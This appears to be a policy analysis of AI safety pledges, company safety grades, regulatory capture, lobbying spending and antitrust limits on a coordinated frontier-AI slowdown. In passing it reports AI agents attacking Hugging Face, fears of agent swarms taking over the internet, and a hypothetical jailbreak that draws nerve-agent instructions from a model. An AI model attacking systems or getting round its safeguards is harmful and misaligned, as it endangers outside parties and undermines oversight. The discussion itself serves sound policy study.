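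The changes may bring in more companies, and a common format makes it easier to compare them, but they do little to show whether the companies' answers are true. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct* notes that the OECD lists participants on its website but says the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. A company can therefore keep its promise to report without showing that it follows the code.

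The Future of Life Institute instead asks outsiders to grade the companies. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, from public documents and a survey of the companies, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
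| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | — | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's report summary shows that, of the eight companies with earlier grades, four received lower grades and one received a higher grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

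The grades are useful, well-informed opinions, but they do not measure whether companies keep promises. A company that promised little could get an F without breaking any promise. Anthropic kept the top grade even after weakening a promise that others had never made. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face attack or xAI's new framework, which took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026).

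The index recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisory group, and reports that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. A threshold does little to constrain a release if the people who want to release the model can also decide that the threshold does not apply.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, it remains uncertain how well the frameworks work, and no standard system of external audits exists. It also describes companies' record of keeping earlier promises as uneven. The 2025 edition's evidence for this uneven record matches the findings of Wang and colleagues, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

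### Why the G7 gets such high marks

Governments appear to keep their promises on AI much better than companies do. Since 1996, the G7 Research Group, a network of academics and students based at the University of Toronto, has checked how well G7 members keep their summit promises. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), by the group's director, reports average compliance of 92% for four AI pledges made between 2018 and 2023, compared with 78% for pledges on all subjects.

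Each of the seven countries and the EU gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the pledge. The group averages these scores, adds one and multiplies by 50 to get a percentage. If six members comply fully and two partly, the average is 0.75 and the result is 88%. If all eight comply only partly, the result is 50%. A score of 88% doesn't mean that governments delivered 88% of what they promised.

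The G7 scored 88% on a 2025 pledge to sustain investment in programmes that help small companies adopt AI, with full scores for six members and partial scores for Japan and the United States. A pledge to use AI in energy systems also scored 88%, according to *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). A 2024 pledge on AI and equal opportunities at work scored 94%, according to *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025). The average across these three pledges and Kirton's four is about 91%.

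But many of these promises were easy to keep. In 2019 the leaders said they would "continue to explore ways" to advance their work on AI, and they scored 100%. A government with any AI policy could hardly have failed to do this. Most governments would also want to help small companies adopt AI even if they hadn't promised to.

The sample is also small. Kirton counts 57 AI pledges by the G7 from 2018 to 2024, and these scores cover five of them. None of the 20 promises the group assessed from the 2025 summit concerned AI safety. Members averaged 74% on a broader set of 22 pledges about digital technology, AI and quantum computing, according to Scott in *G7 France*.

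Governments did much worse on a harder promise outside the G7, missing the deadline ministers set in Seoul for severe-risk thresholds. The companies that made promises in Seoul did publish some thresholds of their own. The G7's high scores are therefore weak evidence that governments would keep a voluntary promise to restrain AI development.

### When a voluntary practice becomes law

Supporters of accords can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that voluntary promises can let companies try out a practice before governments make it compulsory, as has happened with safety frameworks. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By January 2025, a draft of the EU's code of practice included them, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), and California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Lawmakers could see what companies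 were already able to do, which probably helped them write the rules and made it harder for the industry to say that compliance was impossible.

The history also supports the other side, because the frameworks became more reliable once a law backed them. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as European and American compliance deadlines approached. The law seems to have helped with disclosure, but four of those five were the companies that had weakened their promises to pause, the most demanding part of the voluntary system.

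A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to stop training whenever a model crosses a threshold, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". Under such a law, the more careful company takes the greater legal risk. Nobody has shown that this explains the changes of 2025 and 2026, and the companies gave other reasons. A law could avoid the problem by setting a minimum that every framework must contain.

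### An audit that could settle the dispute

The evidence so far does not show which companies changed because of a promise and which would have acted anyway. There is also little evidence of what they do in private. An independent audit of one set of promises over several years could answer both questions, as long as the auditors fixed the tests at the start and compared companies that signed with similar ones that did not.

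Suppose that signatories carry out 40% of a list of safety practices before they sign and 70% three years later. If companies that never signed went from 30% to 55% over the same period, the signatories improved by only five percentage points more, and the promise might explain little of the change. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a careful comparison would leave some doubt.

The auditors would need access to security records and internal tests, and someone other than the companies should choose and pay them. They could keep sensitive details secret and still publish whether each company had passed. Wang and colleagues recommend a simpler first step, in which companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did about each part. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, though the company writes the page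 and decides which actions count.

The most useful evidence would come from cases where keeping a promise required a sacrifice. Auditors could record each time a model approached a threshold, who knew, what the company's framework required, and whether the company delayed the model or changed the framework. A few documented cases of a company giving up a profitable release to keep its promise would strengthen the case for accords more than another dozen published frameworks.

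## Do safety rules restrain the largest companies or protect them?

A law that turned voluntary promises into duties would raise the cost of developing AI, and people disagree about which companies it would hurt. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke in favour of limits on frontier AI within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan from Anthropic's Dario Amodei "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb."

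People on both the right and the left make versions of this charge. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, argues that big business doesn't need to capture rules it created itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Sacks has also questioned the companies' motives, suggesting in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the new calls for reform, was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Motives are hard to prove, but the claim about costs can be tested without knowing the motives.

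According to the capture claim, licensing, testing and reporting cost about the same whatever a company's size, so small companies leave the market or never enter it, and large ones gain more from weaker competition than they spend on compliance. The opposing claim is that lawmakers can exempt companies below a certain size, so that the rules burden only the largest. The first claim could be true of some rules and the second of others.

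### What a $2 million rule costs

A hypothetical rule shows how much the exemption matters. It requires tests, reports and an audit that together cost any developer $2 million a year.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% of revenue | Nothing |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

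Sacks would be right about a law without the exemption. The smallest company would pay a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest, and if its profit were 10% of revenue, the rule would take all of that profit.

With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing. The company at $500 million still pays 40 times the giant's share of revenue, but 0.4% is unlikely to put it out of business or stop it from growing. If the rule cost $50 million a year, a company that reached the threshold would suddenly owe 10% of its revenue, so it might hold back its growth or split in two to stay below the threshold.

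The exemption doesn't make $2 million a greater burden for the largest company, so a rule like this will restrain the largest companies only through what it makes them do. An audit that leads a company to fix a dangerous model is a real restraint, even if it costs only 0.01% of the company's revenue. If the audit changes nothing, the company can still use it as evidence of good conduct.

Some of the proposed duties would cost large companies more than small ones. Amodei also wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. If a large laboratory's next model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a 90-day delay would cost it $900 million, while a small laboratory might lose very little. But a pause that applied to everyone could also help the leader by making it harder for the others to catch up.

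Revenue is also an imperfect guide to danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale would be exempt, even if it were training one of the most capable models. Lawmakers could use a computing power threshold instead, or as well, but that can also catch a small company that trains one large model.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Nobody yet has good data on how AI safety rules affect competition. The nearest tested case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law enforceable since 25 May 2018. It applies to companies of almost any size and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

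Two groups of economists studied the GDPR's effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. These vendors often receive visitors' personal data, so a website that uses them takes on some legal risk. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) repeatedly visited leading websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, 2022) used similar records from a public archive, starting a year before the law took effect. Both groups measured concentration as the sum of squared market shares.

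| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | More than 27,000 | More than 110,000 |
| Period | 2018 | May 2017 to November 2018 |
| Where the visits came from | France, through a private network | Servers in California |
| Concentration index | From 146 to 171, up 17% | Up 16 points from 951, or 1.7% |
| Google's share of all links to vendors | From 28.8% to 31.9% | Up 0.3 percentage points from 29.7% |

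The two index figures are not comparable, because Johnson and colleagues counted each of Google's services as a separate vendor, while Peukert and colleagues added them together. Google's share is a better comparison, and it rose about ten times as much in Johnson and colleagues' study. This is probably because many sites treated European visitors differently, and the California servers used in Peukert and colleagues' study could detect only changes that websites also made for Americans.

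In the week after the deadline, websites used about 15% fewer vendors, and they mostly dropped the smaller ones. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Excluding Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly. Both companies lost customers, with the proportion of sites using Facebook falling from 49.8% to 45%, but they gained market share because their competitors lost more.

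Johnson and colleagues found that overall concentration had returned to its starting level by the end of 2018, but advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. In the larger study, Google gained 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video players and 0.4 in services that deliver website content.

Neither group could find a set of websites fully unaffected by the law, so other changes in a fast-moving market may explain part of the results, especially the later ones. They also had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether Google used its larger share to charge more. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and stricter enforcement might have had larger or longer effects. Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use fell and concentration rose both times websites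 expected tougher enforcement, in 2020 and 2021. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a wider review, concludes that economists have largely, though not universally, found harm to companies, including harm to competition. It also finds evidence of some real gains in privacy.

AI safety rules differ from the GDPR in ways that mostly weaken the capture claim. The GDPR restricts how companies share data with one another, which favours a company like Google that can do many jobs with data it already holds. A duty to test models gives large companies no such advantage. A frontier developer also spends so much on training that a few million dollars in compliance costs will rarely decide whether it enters the market. And lawmakers can exempt small developers from testing more easily than small websites from protecting people's data.

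Even if small developers are exempt from safety rules, customers may still prefer large ones. In the GDPR studies, websites chose to drop small vendors, probably in part because a well-known vendor looked legally safer. A hospital that is liable for the AI it uses might likewise choose a large developer with many audits over an exempt start-up with none. The start-up would then have to pay for an audit anyway or lose the sale. Governments could reduce this problem by offering small developers cheap standard tests that customers would accept.

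### Capture by weak rules

In everyday argument, "regulatory capture" usually means heavy rules that keep newcomers out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define it more broadly in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Their definition also covers a company that persuades lawmakers to pass a law too weak to protect the public.

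In 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024, most experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One thought AI companies had not yet had enough commercial success to bother with barriers against rivals, a reason that no longer holds. The other said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

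A former congressional staffer described a more specific way a large company could gain. It might ask lawmakers to write its existing practices into law, which would cost it nothing extra and force its competitors to match them. Those competitors could be large companies too. Anthropic, for instance, could gain an advantage over Meta if it already did more of what a law required.

The experts most often said that the industry influences policy through agenda-setting (15 interviews) and direct advocacy (13). For example, companies that promote their own safety policies can shape what lawmakers consider a reasonable rule. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 legal paper, argues that this is hard to avoid because lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which have both the knowledge and a stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial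 Intelligence* (2025) points out that such influence need not involve corruption. It opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, but notes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

The interviews are good evidence of what informed people feared, but not of the rules' effects. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and no rules for such models were being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU. Most interviewees did not think American policy had been captured. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, since companies that oppose regulation can make them out of self-interest.

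In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of large international AI events for signs of industry influence and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's summary compares the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is better evidence that companies tried to influence a rule than that the rule would have been better without their influence.

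### Money for and against regulation

AI companies are spending much more on politics than they did when Wei and colleagues held their interviews. The table shows what five of them spent on federal lobbying during part of 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2026 | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | First half |
| Meta | $5.9 million | Third quarter |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | First half |
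| Anthropic | $3.53 million | First half |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | First half |

Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). It covers only three months and was the highest of any big tech company for that period. The other figures come from the Financial Times, as relayed in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on lobbying and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports another jump in the third quarter, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

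Lobbying totals don't show whether a company supports or opposes safety rules. Companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on, but not whether they want a bill to pass, and they spend much of the money on other matters, such as data centres.

It is easier to tell which side election spending supports. Much of it goes through super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations to industry-affiliated super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. The donors it names are OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

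The two main political networks on AI regulation are Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future opposes state AI rules and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the super PACs on its side wanted to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. Public First supports regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm in February 2026.

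Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept through election filings. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to his figures as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). About $21.3 million of that, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. Bores, who lost in June, said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

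The opponents of regulation did worse in November. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in competitive races went to losers. Her total of $250 million combines the two industries, so it doesn't show how much AI money went to losing candidates. The defeats also don't show that voters rejected the super PACs' views on AI, since voters had many other reasons for their choices.

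The split in spending is evidence against the simplest version of the capture claim, in which everyone at the top of the industry expects safety rules to protect them from newcomers. Some of them have spent tens of millions of dollars to stop such rules, so they evidently expect to lose more from the rules than they would gain.

But the split is consistent with narrower kinds of capture. Anthropic might gain from a law that fits its existing practices, and its opponents might gain from having no law. People can also oppose one kind of rule and support another. Brockman is on Campaign Legal Center's list of donors, and in November he and Altman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. A company could sincerely want one demanding federal law instead of many state laws, or it could want a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones. Its donations would look the same in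 either case, so telling the two apart requires reading the bill.

A rule can be good even if a company profits from it. Smoke alarm makers profit when a government requires alarms in every home, and the alarms still save lives. Lawmakers should ask whether a smaller company could meet the same safety aim more cheaply.

### Start-ups and open-weight developers

Sacks's best argument is about small companies that adapt models for particular customers. He wrote that Amodei's plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models". If a consultancy adapted 40 models a year, charged $100,000 for each and had to put every one through a $50,000 safety test, testing would take half its revenue. A large laboratory with a single model family could spread the cost of its tests over millions of users.

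This is a strong objection to any rule that applies to every model, but a much weaker one to a rule for frontier developers, because the laboratory that trained the original model would do the testing. The consultancy would need its own test only if it had made the model substantially more dangerous, for example by removing its safeguards.

Some duties are impossible for developers of open-weight models to meet, however much they spend. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, correct faults or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to other people's copies. A law that required every developer to be able to shut down a released model would therefore ban open-weight releases above the threshold. An exemption based on revenue would not help a large company that wanted to publish its weights.

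The capture claim is most convincing here, because a ban like that would protect the largest closed developers more than any reporting duty could. Customers would lose an alternative they can run on their own machines, and governments would lose their main safeguard against a foreign supplier cutting them off.

Open-weight models also pose a real danger. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. A company's small size doesn't limit the harm its model can do, so exempting small developers completely could leave some dangerous models uncovered. A fairer rule would require an open-weight model to be tested before release, on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards, and would not require controls that the developer cannot maintain. If the model failed, a developer of any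 size would have to keep the weights private.

The argument that safety rules burden start-ups can also serve large companies. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. Mistral was small and had reason to fear the cost of complying. But in February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, so an exemption meant for a European start-up could also have helped one of the largest American companies.

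### What the first years of enforcement could show

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law for large frontier developers took effect in January 2026. Researchers could use both to test the two claims if regulators collect the right information.

| What to measure | Result that would support the capture claim | Result that would count against it |
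|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending by size of company | Exempt companies spend heavily because customers demand it | Covered companies do nearly all the spending |
| Companies close to the threshold | Unusually many stay just below it | Companies grow past it as before |
| New developers | Fewer start up than in places without such a law | About as many start up |
| Sales to hospitals, banks and other cautious buyers | Small suppliers lose share | Small suppliers keep their share |
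| Open-weight releases | Developers withhold safe models because of the law | Developers withhold only models that fail tests |
| Conduct of the largest companies | They file reports and change nothing | They delay or repair models after tests |

The last row matters most for the claim that safety rules restrain the largest companies. A law could leave start-ups unharmed and still fail to restrain these companies if they completed the paperwork without changing what they do. Regulators could check by recording each release that a company delayed or changed because of a required test.

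There are so few frontier developers that one company's exit from the market would prove little about the law. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, will cover many more suppliers, so they should give better evidence on costs and market entry. Researchers will still need several years of data, because the GDPR's effect looked very different after six months than it did after one week.

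They will also need data on prices and market shares from before the rules took effect, which the GDPR studies only partly had. Regulators can still collect this baseline for duties that do not yet apply, but only before companies start preparing to comply.

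## Can rival companies agree to slow down under antitrust law?

Antitrust law usually allows competitors to warn one another about dangerous flaws in their AI models and agree on a common way to test them. In the United States and the EU, it probably prohibits them from agreeing to delay a model or stop training bigger ones unless a government requires it. This distinction became urgent in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic called on rival laboratories to coordinate a slowdown and several of their leaders responded favourably.

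### Who asked to slow down

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had made a similar request in June, when it became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing or staging frontier development so safeguards can keep up.

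The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). Willison (2026) gave a later total of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

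OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government, alongside other labs". That wording is legally careful, because companies that jointly ask a government to act face much less antitrust risk than companies that make a private deal.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

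1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The attraction for safety is that no company would lose customers by being careful. A competition lawyer would see this as the harm, because the risk of losing customers normally makes companies improve their products.

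Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law instead. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had spoken in favour of limits the day before.

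Congress could probably lawfully require companies to wait 60 days, but companies that privately agreed among themselves to the same delay could be forming an illegal cartel.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts applying it work through roughly three questions.

The first question is whether the companies agreed at all. Any company may slow down by itself, and several may do so at the same time for the same reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. But an agreement need not be written down. A company that publicly promised to pause "if our rivals do" would be closer to making an offer than one that simply paused.

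The court then looks at what the companies agreed to do. It condemns agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output almost automatically, without measuring their effects. If three companies all hold back their new models for six months, customers keep paying for the old ones, and none of the three has to fear losing them to a better one. For less obviously harmful agreements, the court applies the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

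If there are such benefits, the last question is whether the companies could have achieved them in a less restrictive way.

A US court can fine a company $100 million or more for taking part in a criminal cartel and send its executives to prison for up to ten years. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $5 of value a month during a six-month delay, their losses would be $300 million and the companies could owe $900 million.

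In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But under the same article, an agreement is lawful if the companies prove that it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts nothing that isn't indispensable, and leaves real competition in the market.

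*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), the fullest legal analysis of AI cooperation, examines 14 forms of it, mainly under EU law. These range from sharing "windfall" profits to helping another developer so that neither has to race. OpenAI promised the second kind in its 2018 charter, which says it will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI and start assisting it. Hua and Belfield concluded that several forms of cooperation could infringe Article 101, and suggested steps to reduce the risk. They wrote before any laboratory had proposed an industry-wide slowdown, so they were not responding to lobbying for one.

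### Why safety is a weak defence

Companies might argue that the rules should be different when competition itself is dangerous. In the 1970s, a professional society of American engineers used this argument to defend its ban on price competition among members, saying that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe bridges and buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that courts could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition was a bad idea in a particular industry.

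An agreement to slow AI because racing is dangerous looks uncomfortably similar. An antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the ruling as a reason not to let agencies offset harm to competition with other benefits. The same expert worried that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many others, depending on the social and economic aims of the day.

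AI companies would have a better argument if they could show that cooperation gave customers a better product. A model that doesn't leak data or hack its owner's suppliers is worth more to a buyer, so joint work on safety can benefit competition in the ordinary sense. The argument is weaker for harms to outsiders. If an agent attacks a hospital that never bought it, a slowdown would help the hospital but not the agent's customers. EU guidelines are somewhat more generous because they let companies count benefits to society if the people who gain largely overlap with the consumers who pay. So many people use AI that the overlap might be large.

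Two antitrust cases against carmakers, neither involving prices, serve as warnings. In 1969 the four main American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls through an arrangement they had presented as cooperation against smog. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. In the European case, the companies' engineers had met regularly, partly for legitimate technical work, and the Commission told them that some of that work, such as standardising a filler neck, was acceptable.

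### Three agreements, from least to most risky

| Agreement | What each company still decides alone | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a report of a vulnerability | Everything about its own models | Low |
| Adopt a common safety test | When to release a model and, ideally, whether to use the test | Low to moderate |
| Train nothing above a set scale for six months | Prices and features, but not the size of its next model | High |

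In the simplest case, an AI lab discovers that a sequence of questions gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. It sends the questions to its rivals, who find the same flaw in their models and fix it. All their products improve, and no company has promised to sell less or later. The US antitrust agencies considered a similar kind of exchange in 2014 and said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

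The report becomes riskier if it includes commercial plans. Telling a rival that the company's next model has a particular flaw helps the rival protect the public, but adding that the model is due on 4 March at half the current price also helps it decide when to launch and what to charge. The company should remove the date and price before sending the report. It should also consider who receives it, because if a group of large companies kept the report from small competitors, those competitors' users would be left exposed.

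The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already organises the exchange of safety information between rival companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Since March 2025 its members have had an agreement to tell one another about ways around models' safeguards, attempted attacks and dangerous new abilities. They made it without an antitrust exemption, which is good evidence that companies do not need one for the easiest cases. But xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, so warnings shared within the forum do not reach every frontier laboratory.

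A common test is also usually lawful. Industries often agree on standards, and buyers benefit when they can compare products. EU guidelines treat a standard as lawful in most cases if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, companies are free not to use it, and everyone can access it on fair terms. Common tests become a problem when the companies that write them can use them to exclude rivals.

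Three large laboratories' models might, for example, behave dangerously in 0.8% of tests and a small competitor's in 1.2%. If the three set the pass mark at 1%, hospitals and banks may stop buying from the small company. That is a good result if 1.2% is too dangerous, but if anything below 2% is safe enough, the pass mark protects the large laboratories from a rival. A court would struggle to tell which was true afterwards, so outside experts should choose the pass mark before anyone has seen the scores.

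In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices sat on the committee that interpreted the engineering society's safety code. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a competitor's new device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law.

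The riskiest agreement would be a promise among the leading laboratories not to train any model above a set scale for six months. They could still compete on price and on smaller models, but they would all have given up one of the main ways to improve their products. An American court could condemn this outright as a limit on output. If it applied the rule of reason instead, the companies would still have to explain why they couldn't each finish their safety work before release without a joint promise. Their honest answer would be that competition makes waiting too expensive, which is close to the argument the Supreme Court rejected in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States.

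In the EU, the companies could argue that a safer model is technical progress and that consumers share in it. It would be harder to prove that the six-month delay was indispensable and that real competition remained if every leading developer had joined. The outcome is uncertain because no court has decided a case like this, and the risk of triple damages would probably discourage executives from being the first to test the law.

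Some designs would also look more suspicious than others. Suppose one laboratory is 12 months ahead of the next. A cap on scale would let the second one keep improving until it reached the cap, so after six months the lead could fall to six months. If every company instead stopped all work for six months, the lead would stay at 12 months. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, so critics would scrutinize which design it preferred.

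### How the authorities and the courts have responded

Subscribers to AI services sued on 18 September, about a week after Amodei's first essay appeared. The case is called *Buist v. Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*). According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying customers.

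The plaintiffs have two large problems. First, they must show that the companies agreed on something, but the public record mostly shows executives praising an essay. US law also protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for a rule that would benefit them, so asking Congress for a slowdown is not in itself unlawful. Second, they must show that subscribers have already lost something. But even a weak lawsuit shows that companies would still be exposed to private claims if the government promised not to prosecute.

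American officials have mostly been hostile to an exemption. On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Two Republican senators criticised the idea of an exemption on the same day (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*).

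The companies kept asking for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. By October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators, and the administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Congress had not granted an exemption by early December.

Officials were more open to narrower cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, was concerned about the need to regulate AI companies but saw competition between them as a way to reduce risk. The White House accord commits six competitors to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, so the administration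 evidently accepts some joint work.

### Guidance, exemption or mandate

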